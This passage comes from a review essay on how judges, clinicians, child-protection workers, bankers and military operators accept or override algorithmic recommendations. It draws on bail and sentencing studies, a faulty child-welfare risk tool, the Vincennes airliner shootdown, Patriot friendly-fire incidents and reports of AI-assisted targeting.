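Participants never accepted or rejected a recommendation, and the scenarios had no agreed right answer, so the study can't measure overreliance or underreliance. All the scenarios were serious, and none of the three conditions changed how much harm a wrong choice would do. The study is relevant to the nurse because the software's agreement with her is a poor reason to trust it. If she tends to underestimate heart attacks in younger women and the software does too, she will trust it most in the cases where both underestimate the risk.

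A study of emergency staff would be a better test, and one project plans to work with them. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* is a protocol for improving triage with real-time evaluation and AI, and reports no results yet. It cites earlier studies in which 14.5% to 33% of patients received the wrong triage category, and it criticises research for concentrating on triage systems and neglecting clinicians' biases. Those error rates leave plenty of room for AI to help, but they also mean that the staff who are supposed to catch its mistakes often make triage mistakes themselves.

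### How a risk score can change priorities

Experiments in criminal justice raise a different problem. A judge who must decide whether to detain a defendant before trial needs a view of how likely the defendant is to abscond or commit a crime. She also needs a view of how bad that would be, compared with jailing someone whom no court has convicted. Call the probability r, the harm from absconding or crime H, and the harm from detention L. Detaining the defendant does less expected harm when

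$$r > \frac{L}{H}$$

A risk score is supposed to change only r, the judge's estimate of the risk. Suppose she puts the risk at 30% and sets her threshold, L/H, at 35%, so she would release the defendant. If a score persuades her that the risk is 40%, she will detain him because her belief has changed. But a score of 30% could also lead her to detain him. It matches her estimate, but seeing a number about danger at the top of the file may make her give more weight to preventing crime and less to the defendant's liberty. If her threshold falls to 25%, she will detain him even though her estimate of the risk is still 30%.

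When a risk score changes judges' beliefs about how dangerous defendants are, researchers can check those beliefs against what the defendants went on to do. A score can also change how much liberty judges are willing to sacrifice for safety, but researchers can't use defendants' later behavior to assess that change because the trade-off is a question for law and politics. The change can occur even if the score is accurate and the judge reads it correctly, so neither overreliance nor underreliance describes the problem.

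In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) had 2,140 members of the public make simulated decisions about pretrial release or government loans, with or without a risk score. In the pretrial cases, the score made people's decisions more sensitive to increases in perceived risk. So the score changed how people weighed a defendant's risk, as well as informing them about the defendant.

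This shift increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. If people perceive one group of defendants as riskier on average, giving risk more weight can widen the gap between groups even when nobody's estimates change. In the loan decisions, the score made people more risk-averse in general, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. Green and Chen found that these shifts counteracted the potential benefits of more accurate predictions.

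The two settings differ in severity, since a wrongly detained defendant loses their liberty and a rejected applicant loses a loan. But they also differ in the kind of risk, the information available and the purpose of the decision, so the comparison can't show that the threat to someone's liberty caused people to respond differently.

The participants were not judges and may have had no settled view of how to balance liberty and safety. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen found that online participants predicted defendants' behaviour less accurately than a risk score did, even after seeing the score. They also judged the score's accuracy poorly. One might expect professional judges to do better at both tasks.

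In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (2020), Skeem, Scurich and Monahan had 340 judges with sentencing experience each read about an invented defendant and choose a sentence. They randomly varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent, and whether the file included information from a risk assessment.

| Defendant | Judges choosing incarceration, without risk information | With risk information |
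|---|---|---|
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |

The same information made judges about 15 percentage points less likely to incarcerate the affluent defendant and about 15 points more likely to incarcerate the poor one. Without separating the results by wealth, there would have appeared to be almost no effect, because the average likelihood of incarceration was about 53% with and without the information.

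A change in priorities could explain this pattern. When judges think mainly about blame, they may treat poverty as a reason for leniency, since a poor defendant has had fewer choices. A risk assessment may shift their attention to future crime, so that they treat poverty as a sign of risk instead. The judges' beliefs could also have changed, if they interpreted the risk information differently for the two defendants. The sentences alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that even judges with sentencing experience did not respond to the score consistently.

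Professional judges in the French studies seemed to resist the influence of crime news, but that news may have been easier to ignore than a risk assessment because it had no bearing on the case. A risk assessment is part of the file, and the judge is meant to use it.

### Invented cases and frequent errors

The cases in these experiments were serious, but participants were not responsible for anyone's care and knew their answers would not harm anyone. The doctors in Qazi's study diagnosed fictitious patients, and the intensive-care patients in the nursing study were real but had been treated long before. A doctor treating a patient might read more carefully, or might worry about blame and follow the recommendation that was easier to defend.

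A doctor treating a patient can resolve a doubt by examining the patient again, ordering another test or asking a colleague, while participants in these experiments have only the written case. The studies may therefore exaggerate overreliance on AI among professionals who can seek further evidence, but they are a better guide to how professionals behave when they review files from a distance.

Wrong advice was also far more common than it should be in practice. It accompanied 30% of the later mammograms and half of the cases in the doctors' treatment group. When errors are rare, a large drop in accuracy on wrong advice can have little effect on a reviewer's overall accuracy. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time with good suggestions and 45.5% with bad ones. Their overall accuracy would be about 71.3% if 30% of suggestions were bad, but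 about 81.6% if only 2% were.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. This result can be reconciled with the experiments because AI can help a screening programme find more cancers overall while making its readers more likely to miss the ones the AI overlooks.

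Reducing the error rate in an experiment could, however, make participants less likely to catch the errors that remain. Participants who see frequent errors may become suspicious, as some of the Australian trainee officers did. A radiologist whose software has been right for months has little reason for suspicion, so her accuracy when it next makes a mistake could be lower than 45.5%.

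## Records from courts, child protection services and hospitals

Unlike those experiments, records from courts and public agencies cover decisions that affected real defendants and families, made by people with full caseloads who could end up in the news for a mistake. But making a decision often prevents anyone from finding out whether it was right.

### What nobody learns after a detention

When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out what he would have done if she had released him. Suppose a risk tool recommends releasing 100 defendants. The judge releases 90 and overrides the tool by detaining the other 10. Of the 90, 9 miss a court date or get arrested for a new crime, a misconduct rate of 10%. Whether her overrides were wise depends on the 10 people in jail:

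| How many of the 10 would have committed misconduct | Misconduct rate if all 100 had gone free | What the overrides did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | Jailed ten people who would have caused no trouble |
| 1 | 10% | No better than detaining people at random |
| 5 | 14% | Picked out unusually risky people |

The court's files would look the same whichever row was true. A researcher who judges the tool only by the people who were released would calculate a 10% misconduct rate in every case. If none of the ten people the judge detained would have caused trouble, this rate makes her overrides look harmless. If five of them would have, it understates how well she chose.

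Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, show how much the missing outcomes can matter for bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. When they assumed that every detained defendant would have committed misconduct if released, none of the judges did worse than the algorithm, but when they assumed that no detained defendant would have, 98% of the judges did worse.

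When cases are randomly assigned, each judge receives a similar mix of defendants, so comparing judges can fill in some of the missing information. If a second judge in the example releases all 100 of her defendants and 14 commit misconduct, about five of the first judge's ten detainees would probably have done so. Few judges release everyone, so researchers extrapolate from those who release most defendants. If judges who release 90% of defendants have a misconduct rate of 10%, and judges who release 95% have a rate of 12%, a straight line through those points gives a rate of 14% at 100%. This estimate assumes that the trend stays linear, but the extrapolation is short when some judges release nearly everyone.

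A judge may also override the tool because she wants fewer people released, even if she agrees with it about who is riskiest. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 85% of defendants, they estimate what would have happened if she had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. This separates how well she spots the tool's errors from how readily she overrides it.

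### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

The court assigned 37,855 cases to 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. It chose effectively at random among the judges working at a given time. Each judge received a report with the defendant's risk scores, a recommendation, and details that the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness. Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. The law allowed them to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again.

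Judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. Angelova and colleagues estimate that these decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better.

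They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random. This estimate is much less reliable, because it changed to 41% and 92% under two other ways of estimating the missing outcomes. The share who did worse than the algorithm stayed above 97% under both.

Releasing everyone would have led to more misconduct in total, even though the misconduct rate would have been 14.7%, compared with 15.9% among the people whom judges actually released. The two rates have different denominators. Judges released 83% of defendants, so about 13.2% of all defendants committed misconduct after release, compared with the 14.7% who would have done so if everyone had been released.

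The more skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. They also had similar levels of experience, although judges who were former police officers were less likely to be in the more skilled group. The main difference seems to have been how judges used information the algorithm lacked. An out-of-state address did little to predict misconduct, but less skilled judges were 9 percentage points less likely to release a defendant who had one than a comparable defendant who didn't. Among the more skilled judges, the gap was 3 points.

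### Violent charges, violent news and elections

Angelova and colleagues report what share of defendants in each group faced a violent charge involving an adult victim. Override rates by type of charge can be calculated from those shares:

| Algorithm's advice | Judge rejected it, violent charge | Judge rejected it, other charges |
|---|---|---|
| Detain | About 48% | About 56% |
| Release | About 11% | About 13% |

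When the charge was violent, judges were somewhat more willing to follow the algorithm's advice to detain, but no more likely to reject its advice to release. After adjusting for risk scores and other case details, Angelova and colleagues found that a violent charge made release 2 to 4 percentage points less likely. The seriousness of the charge therefore had some influence, but far less than whether the algorithm advised detention or release.

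Judges do not seem to have been saving their best judgement for the most dangerous defendants. When Angelova and colleagues counted only arrests for new violent crimes, they estimated that 94% of judges did worse than the algorithm. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, the estimate was 91%.

A shocking case changed the judges' behaviour more clearly. Some judges heard the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release, which a different judge had usually granted. Over the next four shifts, these judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points. It fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. Release rates returned to normal by the fourth shift, much as the effect of crime news on French juries faded within days.

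The extra detentions mostly affected people whom the algorithm rated as low-risk, and the misconduct rate among those released hardly changed. Angelova and colleagues call this an overreaction, but their estimate is too imprecise to establish that. If half of the additional detainees would have committed misconduct, detaining them would have lowered the rate by about 2.4 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of about 5 points either way. The pattern does fit probability neglect, since a stranger's crime is weak evidence of what the next defendant will do.

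Elections test personal stakes more directly, because a judge who faces voters can lose her job over one release. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. This effect faded shortly afterwards. Defendants do not become more dangerous because an election is near, so public scrutiny is the likely cause. Misconduct rates changed little, so the extra deference did not make release decisions noticeably more accurate. The responsibility account predicts this combination when accepting advice becomes easier to defend.

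### Recommendations as cover for leniency

A recommendation to release a defendant can protect the judge, since she can point to it if the defendant commits a crime. In Kentucky, bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Albright used this difference in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases.

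In one version of the abstract, Albright suggests that the recommendations reduced judges' liability for mistakes. The version on the publisher's page makes only the more cautious claim that recommendations changed the consequences of certain decisions for judges. Either way, judges seem to have responded to more than new information about the defendant.

This influence may not last. The Intercept (2020) describes a 2018 study in which the law professor Megan Stevenson examined what happened after Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory. The share of defendants whom judges released without requiring them to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016. Stevenson said judges were returning to their earlier habits. A judge who follows a new tool in its first year may therefore be responding to the reform and the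 attention around it, and may stop once both have faded.

Courts often adopt a tool alongside other reforms, which makes before-and-after comparisons hard to interpret. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports a trial that is easier to interpret, and presents it as the first of its kind in criminal justice. The trial randomly assigned whether a judge received a defendant's risk scores and a recommendation before making an initial release decision, so comparing the two sets of cases can show the effect of that information. But randomising the information does not show what detained defendants would have done if released, and it does not vary how serious the cases are.

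### Virginia judges had other aims

In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced two risk tools for sentencing. One identified low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies, so that judges could keep them out of jail or prison. The other permitted longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants whose scores were just above or just below a cutoff. These defendants are nearly alike, so an abrupt change in sentences at the cutoff is probably due to the recommendation.

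| Tool | Recommendation at the cutoff | Effect on incarceration | Effect on sentence length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent felonies | Avoid jail or prison | 6 points less likely | About 23% shorter |
| Sex offences | Longer sentence permitted | 6 points more likely | 34% longer |

The recommendations clearly influenced judges, but judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations to keep someone out of jail or prison. The overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders did not change, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

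Many of these departures came from leniency toward young defendants and had little to do with spotting errors. Judges have traditionally been lenient with young people because they consider them less blameworthy. Youth is also one of the strongest predictors of crime, so young defendants receive high risk scores. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chances of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants'. The actual rise was 4 points. A judge who accepts that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend can still think he deserves a second chance, and overriding the recommendation for that reason is neither underreliance nor a mistake.

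Stevenson and Doleac expect the same reluctance to affect bail, where judges are supposed to consider only risk. If so, some of the bail judges who appeared to predict badly may instead have been lenient towards the young. To check for this, Angelova and colleagues analysed age groups separately, and they estimate that 84% of judges did worse than the algorithm with defendants aged 25 or under, and 90% with older defendants. Favouring one age group over the other therefore can't explain most of the result, although judges may have had other preferences within each group.

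The tool for sex offences could only authorise harsher sentences, yet sentences for sex offenders became shorter overall after its introduction. High-risk offenders received longer sentences, but shorter sentences for the rest more than offset this. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may have let them be lenient by protecting them from political blame. Judges may instead have concluded that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, but this explanation is weaker because the tool only ranked offenders and gave no reoffending rates.

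Comparing the two tools can't show whether judges treat advice differently when crimes are more serious, because the advice also differed: one tool recommended leniency and the other permitted harsher sentences. Stevenson and Doleac also could not check whether the shorter sentences for sex offenders were mistakes, because most of those offenders were still in prison when the records ended.

Interviews also suggest that judges choose when to rely on a score. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges in four large American criminal courts described pressure to process many cases with few resources, protect the public, impose the least restrictive conditions and withstand public scrutiny. They selectively cited risk scores in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions that eased these pressures. A judge who does this may appear in court records to have followed the score,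 even though she decided first and then used the score to justify her decision.

### When the score on the screen was wrong

To test error detection in the field, researchers need to know when the advice was wrong. A technical fault in a tool used by Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) an unusual opportunity to find out in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. The tool helps child protection workers decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. It rates each call from 1 to 20 according to how likely the children are to be the subject of another call or to be placed outside their home. After the tool's launch in August 2016, the fault fed incorrect data into some of the calculations, often by recording a zero where there should have been a count of past events.

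De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores with the right data and compared them with the scores workers had seen. They analysed 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, including some from before the tool existed. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

Workers often acted as though they had seen the right score. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had understated, compared with about 30% of the others. When the right score would have labelled a call a "mandatory" investigation, workers investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

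Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated calls with overstated scores less often only in the highest range of scores, where the tool could display the mandatory label. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject that label, but they investigated only 66% of the calls that carried it and 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

Workers therefore rejected 43% of the wrong mandatory labels. They accepted 66% of all mandatory labels, so they accepted more than 66% of the right ones. These two shares, 43% and more than 66%, add up to more than 109%. Guessing would give 100%, so workers had a little ability to spot false alarms. Some wrong labels may have been nearly right, such as a score of 17 that appeared as 18.

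A worker who ignored the tool would also investigate many of the calls it wrongly rated as safe, because the caller described something alarming. But the workers did not ignore it. Before the launch, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They seem to have let the score influence them while still judging the calls for themselves, which they could do without noticing that any particular score was wrong.

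Investigation results give some independent support to the workers' decisions. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose risk the tool had understated, compared with 15% of the others. But nobody visited the families whose calls the workers turned away, so the records can't show how many children in danger those workers missed.

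The nursing students who reviewed intensive-care patients also had the right data, but misleading predictions still led them into errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why call workers did better. They heard the allegation themselves, could look up the family's history in the original database, and had time to do so. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Workers who start with the score on their screens might never develop that skill. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the tool showed only a number, and that a convincing summary of the faulty data might have discouraged workers from checking the database.

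The study leaves out the calls with the most serious allegations, bodily injury and sexual abuse, which made up 19% of the calls with scores. The law required the county to investigate these calls, so workers had no discretion over them. The finding therefore applies to calls where harm was possible but less obvious, and it can't show whether workers would catch more errors when a child had clearly been hurt.

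De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a study of human errors in criminal sentencing recommendations in Maryland. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. If fear of freeing a dangerous person made judges check more carefully, they should have caught the lenient errors in violent cases. An official recommendation may instead have made leniency easier to defend, or judges may have welcomed a lighter option.

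### Departures from advice in hospitals

A hospital can sometimes avoid the problem of the missing outcome. Even if the triage nurse sends the pale man to wait instead of moving him ahead of the queue, a heart tracing and blood tests may show whether he was having a heart attack, provided that he stays and receives them. His survival is harder to interpret, because early treatment may have saved him.

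Doctors get much of their advice from written guidelines and, as with AI recommendations, must decide when to depart from it. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and others of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Differences in how much patients stood to benefit from treatment did not justify most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. A wrong decision can seriously harm these patients, but that evidently did not ensure that doctors made good exceptions.

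People can also depart from recommendations because of what they know. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Finkelstein and others which found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do. Angelova and colleagues suggest that greater expertise explains this. Indifference is an unlikely reason, since doctors presumably care a great deal about their own families. Someone who knows why a rule exists can better see when it does not apply, although confidence alone could also lead doctors to depart from guidelines.

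Doctors can overreact to a recent bad outcome, much as the bail judges did. Angelova and colleagues describe research by Singh in which doctors became more likely to perform a caesarean section after the previous patient had complications during a vaginal birth, and the reverse happened after a difficult caesarean. The next patients had worse outcomes as a result. Similarly, a nurse whose last override ended badly might accept the next score too readily, whatever the new patient's symptoms.

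A doctor has to remember a guideline and decide that it applies, while triage software displays a recommendation for a particular patient. That recommendation may be harder to overlook, so how often doctors depart from guidelines could overstate how often they would depart from software.

### Bankers with the final say

Financial advice offers a comparison in which mistakes have less frightening consequences. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large German savings bank that was considering personal loans as an investment for its customers. They gave 27 experienced bankers ten loans each, drawn from a set of 24. The bankers assessed each loan's risk and said whether customers should invest, then did so again after seeing an AI system's risk rating. Yang and colleagues already knew how the loans had turned out, so they could mark every recommendation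 as right or wrong.

The AI's rating influenced the bankers, but their final recommendations matched the AI's in only 70% of cases. On average, they were right about 3 percentage points less often than the AI alone, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not compromise the quality of the advice. With only 27 bankers, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2, so the experiment rules out a very large loss but not a smaller one.

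Any of several differences besides stakes could explain why the bail judges, who risked a great deal, did worse than their algorithm while the bankers did no detectable harm. The bankers risked little, since they were only offered €10 if a randomly chosen recommendation was right. But the AI also gave them only a risk rating, from which they had to form their own recommendation, and they had no caseload waiting. They saw the same seven facts about each borrower as the AI did, so they had no extra details to misread, as some judges misread an out-of-state address.

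In a second stage, the bank's customers chose whether to invest. They followed advice more closely when they knew a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from the AI alone, especially for riskier loans. A follow-up experiment suggested that this was because the banker's involvement reassured people emotionally, not because they expected better advice. Human review may therefore increase trust most when a decision feels risky, whether or not the reviewer has caught any errors.

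### Selective use, and what severity has to do with it

Reviewers with real responsibilities neither obeyed their tools nor ignored them. The table treats advice as rejected when the reviewer chose the other option.

| Reviewers | Advice | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Bail judges | Release | 12% |
| Bail judges | Detain | 54% |
| Virginia sentencing judges | Keep out of jail or prison | More than half |
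| Child protection workers | Investigate, unless a supervisor agrees otherwise | 34% |

Fear of releasing someone dangerous can't fully explain this pattern, because bail judges rejected advice to detain far more often than advice to release. Habit may explain more of it. Judges in that city release most defendants, so following advice to detain means doing something unusual. In Virginia, judges who followed advice to keep someone out of prison had to depart from the sentence they would normally have considered. An unusual decision is also harder to defend if it goes wrong.

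Selective use helps only if reviewers select the right cases. The call workers did this to some extent, as did about a tenth of the bail judges. Most of the bail judges used their discretion just as freely but made release decisions less accurate. Both groups faced severe consequences, so severity alone evidently does not determine whether discretion helps. Access to useful evidence and skill in interpreting it probably matter more.

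Researchers cannot isolate the effect of severity from these records because serious cases differ from minor ones in other ways. The bail algorithm, for example, based its advice mainly on a defendant's history and not on the current charge, so about 18% of the people it recommended detaining were charged with an offence against a person, compared with 45% of those it recommended releasing. A researcher who compares overrides for more and less serious charges is therefore also comparing defendants with different histories and advice.

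Workload limits what reviewers can do about a serious case. Allegheny County investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it adopted the tool, probably because its staff could not handle more. Investigating an extra call because it sounded serious meant not investigating another. A worker who rejected an "investigate" label may have agreed that the family was at risk but thought another child needed the visit more.

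Public blame also tends to increase with severity, since newspapers and political opponents pay more attention to a murder than to a missed court date. The election study shows that scrutiny can change how judges use advice even when the cases stay the same. If judges defer more in murder cases, it could be because the harm is greater or because voters will hear about it, and court files don't record the judges' motives.

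## Accident investigations and reports from war

After a fatal military mistake, investigators can ask the people involved for their reasons and compare their answers with computer recordings. This lets them study events that researchers could not stage in a laboratory, such as a crew in a gunfight passing on false information about an airliner.

Accident investigations can't show how often mistakes happen, because they start from a disaster. Suppose investigators examine ten mistaken shootdowns and find that nine of the crews were under severe stress. Those ten cases can't show whether stress made mistakes more likely, because that also depends on how many decisions crews made with and without it. If crews made 1,000 decisions about whether to fire, 900 of them under severe stress, the error rate was 1% with or without it. If only 500 were under severe stress, the error rate was 1.8% with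 it and 0.2% without it.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship used Aegis, a system that combines radar, displays and missile controls. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the seven-minute flight from Aegis recordings and testimony from the ship's crew.

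The *Vincennes* was firing at Iranian gunboats when the plane left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. American intelligence had warned of a possible attack that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the airfield. After one of its guns jammed, the ship turned so sharply that books and loose equipment fell from desks in the control room.

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded (distances in nautical miles) | What the crew did or believed |
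|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, at 900 feet | Some heard that Iranian fighters might have taken off |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reported a radio code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship told its commanders that an F-14 was approaching, and one officer suggested it might be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain, Will Rogers, held fire while the ship sent more warnings |
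| 06:53 | 15 miles, about 11,000 feet | Late in this minute, Rogers began to hear that the plane was descending |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Rogers turned the firing key five seconds into the minute |

The plane was still climbing when the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, and it had never sent the F-14 code. The operator had selected the plane on his screen as it left the runway, but his code reader stayed aimed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds. It may have picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground there.

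The operators' consoles showed the right altitude, but the large screens Rogers used could not show altitude in real time. He was watching the gunboats and relied on spoken reports about the plane. The false reports came mainly from a petty officer whose job was to pass on such information. Rogers's chief adviser on air threats repeated them without checking his own console, and later said he had found these colleagues reliable.

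Three other crew members supported the petty officer's belief that the plane was descending. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that they might not have reached that belief independently. If they had only heard the petty officer say it, their agreement added no evidence, though it may have made his report more convincing.

The plane's silence was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The ship's warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for, and the airline pilot was busy with his climb and probably wasn't listening to the emergency frequency.

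### How investigators explained the false altitude

The crew's testimony differed so much from the recordings that Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. Based on their advice, he concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The petty officer was convinced that an F-14 was attacking and may have unconsciously made the evidence fit that belief, which Fogarty called "scenario fulfillment".

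The specialists arrived after the hearing had closed and had to infer the crew's mental state from what had happened. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer had confused altitude with range. As the plane came closer, its range fell from 15 miles to 12, 11 and 10. Anyone who took those numbers for thousands of feet would have thought the plane was descending 1,000 feet per mile, the same rate General George Crist, the regional commander, gives for the false reports. Stress could have made this mistake more likely, but people also misread numbers when calm.

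Witnesses' memories can't settle the matter. One supervisor remembered the plane at 7,800 feet, an altitude it passed through while falling, about half a minute after the missiles hit. Official accounts were also unreliable at first. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe originally described the plane as diving and outside its air corridor, and Fogarty's report contradicted him on both points.

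Officials disagreed about how much the altitude mistake mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis data. Crist thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal, while Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the decision. Rogers had held fire at 20 miles even though he believed the plane was an F-14, and fired after hearing that it was descending. But by then the plane was also approaching 10 miles, and his defensive missiles would be less likely to work inside that range. The investigation can't show which of these changes persuaded him.

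In their West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. According to Crowe's review, however, Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft. It supplied an altitude and a radio code, which people had to interpret. There is no sign that the crew discounted the altitude because it came from a machine. Rogers never saw it, and his adviser didn't look at it. The crew had trusted another electronic reading, the F-14 code, too readily.

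### Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British fighter and an American one, killing three people, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot bombed a radar in response.

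Kahn and colleagues explain in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* how the Patriot air defense system divides work between software and people. The software can label an aircraft as friendly, unknown or hostile based on its position, speed, electronic emissions and response to a coded radio challenge. In automatic mode, the system fires unless someone stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it ranks the threats and a person decides whether to fire.

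In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a human operator confirmed the attack after the software misidentified a friendly aircraft. According to MIT Technology Review, the software displayed its conclusions as icons on a screen. An icon showed what the software had concluded, but not how strong the evidence was. The operator's confirmation therefore offered little protection unless the operator had another way to check the identification.

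The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, published a summary of its inquiry into Patriot's performance, though SpaceNews reports that the full version is classified. The panel concluded that the systems had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets. It also found that equipment for telling friend from enemy had worked poorly, and that the military could not combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. An operator who doubted an icon on the screen may therefore have had little other information to check it against.

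Training had left operators less able to question the software. For 12 years, officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of their skills for tracking aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Kahn and colleagues cite criticism that the training emphasised rote drills over judgement. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default and warned that operators would have very little time to decide about ballistic missiles. Fighter planes are much slower, so operators who had learned to fire quickly may not have used all the time they had.

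Kahn and colleagues also say that Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged operators to trust it without question. But the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* notes that the physicist Theodore Postol co-wrote an influential study criticising Patriot's performance in that war. If Postol was right, operators trusted Patriot partly because its record had been exaggerated.

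Postol also argued that operators had no reason to fire at any aeroplane in 2003, because Iraq's air force was grounded. In terms of the threshold account, the probability that an aircraft was hostile was close to zero before anyone looked at the screen. But an operator could use that knowledge to spare a pilot only if they knew the target was an aeroplane. If the software had labelled it a missile, the operator would first have had to doubt the label.

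Patriots apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles during the invasion, so two of the 11 targets they reportedly destroyed (18%) were friendly aircraft. This percentage doesn't measure how often operators mistook friendly aircraft for enemies, because that calculation would also have to include every friendly aircraft that the batteries tracked and correctly left alone.

According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the Board called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. These accounts of the Patriot incidents focus on training and equipment. Stress received more emphasis in the *Vincennes* case, perhaps partly because Fogarty consulted a psychiatrist.

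### What is known about reviews in Gaza and Iran

Far less evidence is public about how people review AI-generated targets in current wars. Kahn and colleagues write in a West Point paper that Israel has used two systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. According to early reports, people had only seconds to review Lavender's recommendations. The Israeli military has denied that software chooses its targets and said that analysts must examine each one independently.

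Kahn and colleagues conclude that the early reports were probably wrong about how many seconds reviewers took. They cite a 2024 account by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin to argue that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. They make this argument in a footnote and give no records of review times, so both their conclusion and the original claim remain unverified.

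Even a careful review may save few people if commanders require little confidence that a target is a combatant. Suppose they allow strikes on anyone who is at least 80% likely to be a combatant, and the software accurately rates 100 people at 80%. About 20 of them will not be combatants. A reviewer who learns nothing beyond the rating will approve all 100 strikes, whether they spend ten seconds or an hour on each person.

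In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven system to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Those times don't measure how long commanders spent considering the information. Getting it sooner could leave them more time to check each target, or it could lead them to attack more targets.

Shereshevsky considers the growing number of targets a more serious risk than automation bias. In his example, a human-led process finds 100 targets in a year and an AI system produces 50 in a day. One person reviewing the AI system's targets for ten hours a day would have 12 minutes for each, however calm and sceptical they were. Shereshevsky also points out that people who say reviewers rubber-stamp targets often lack empirical evidence.

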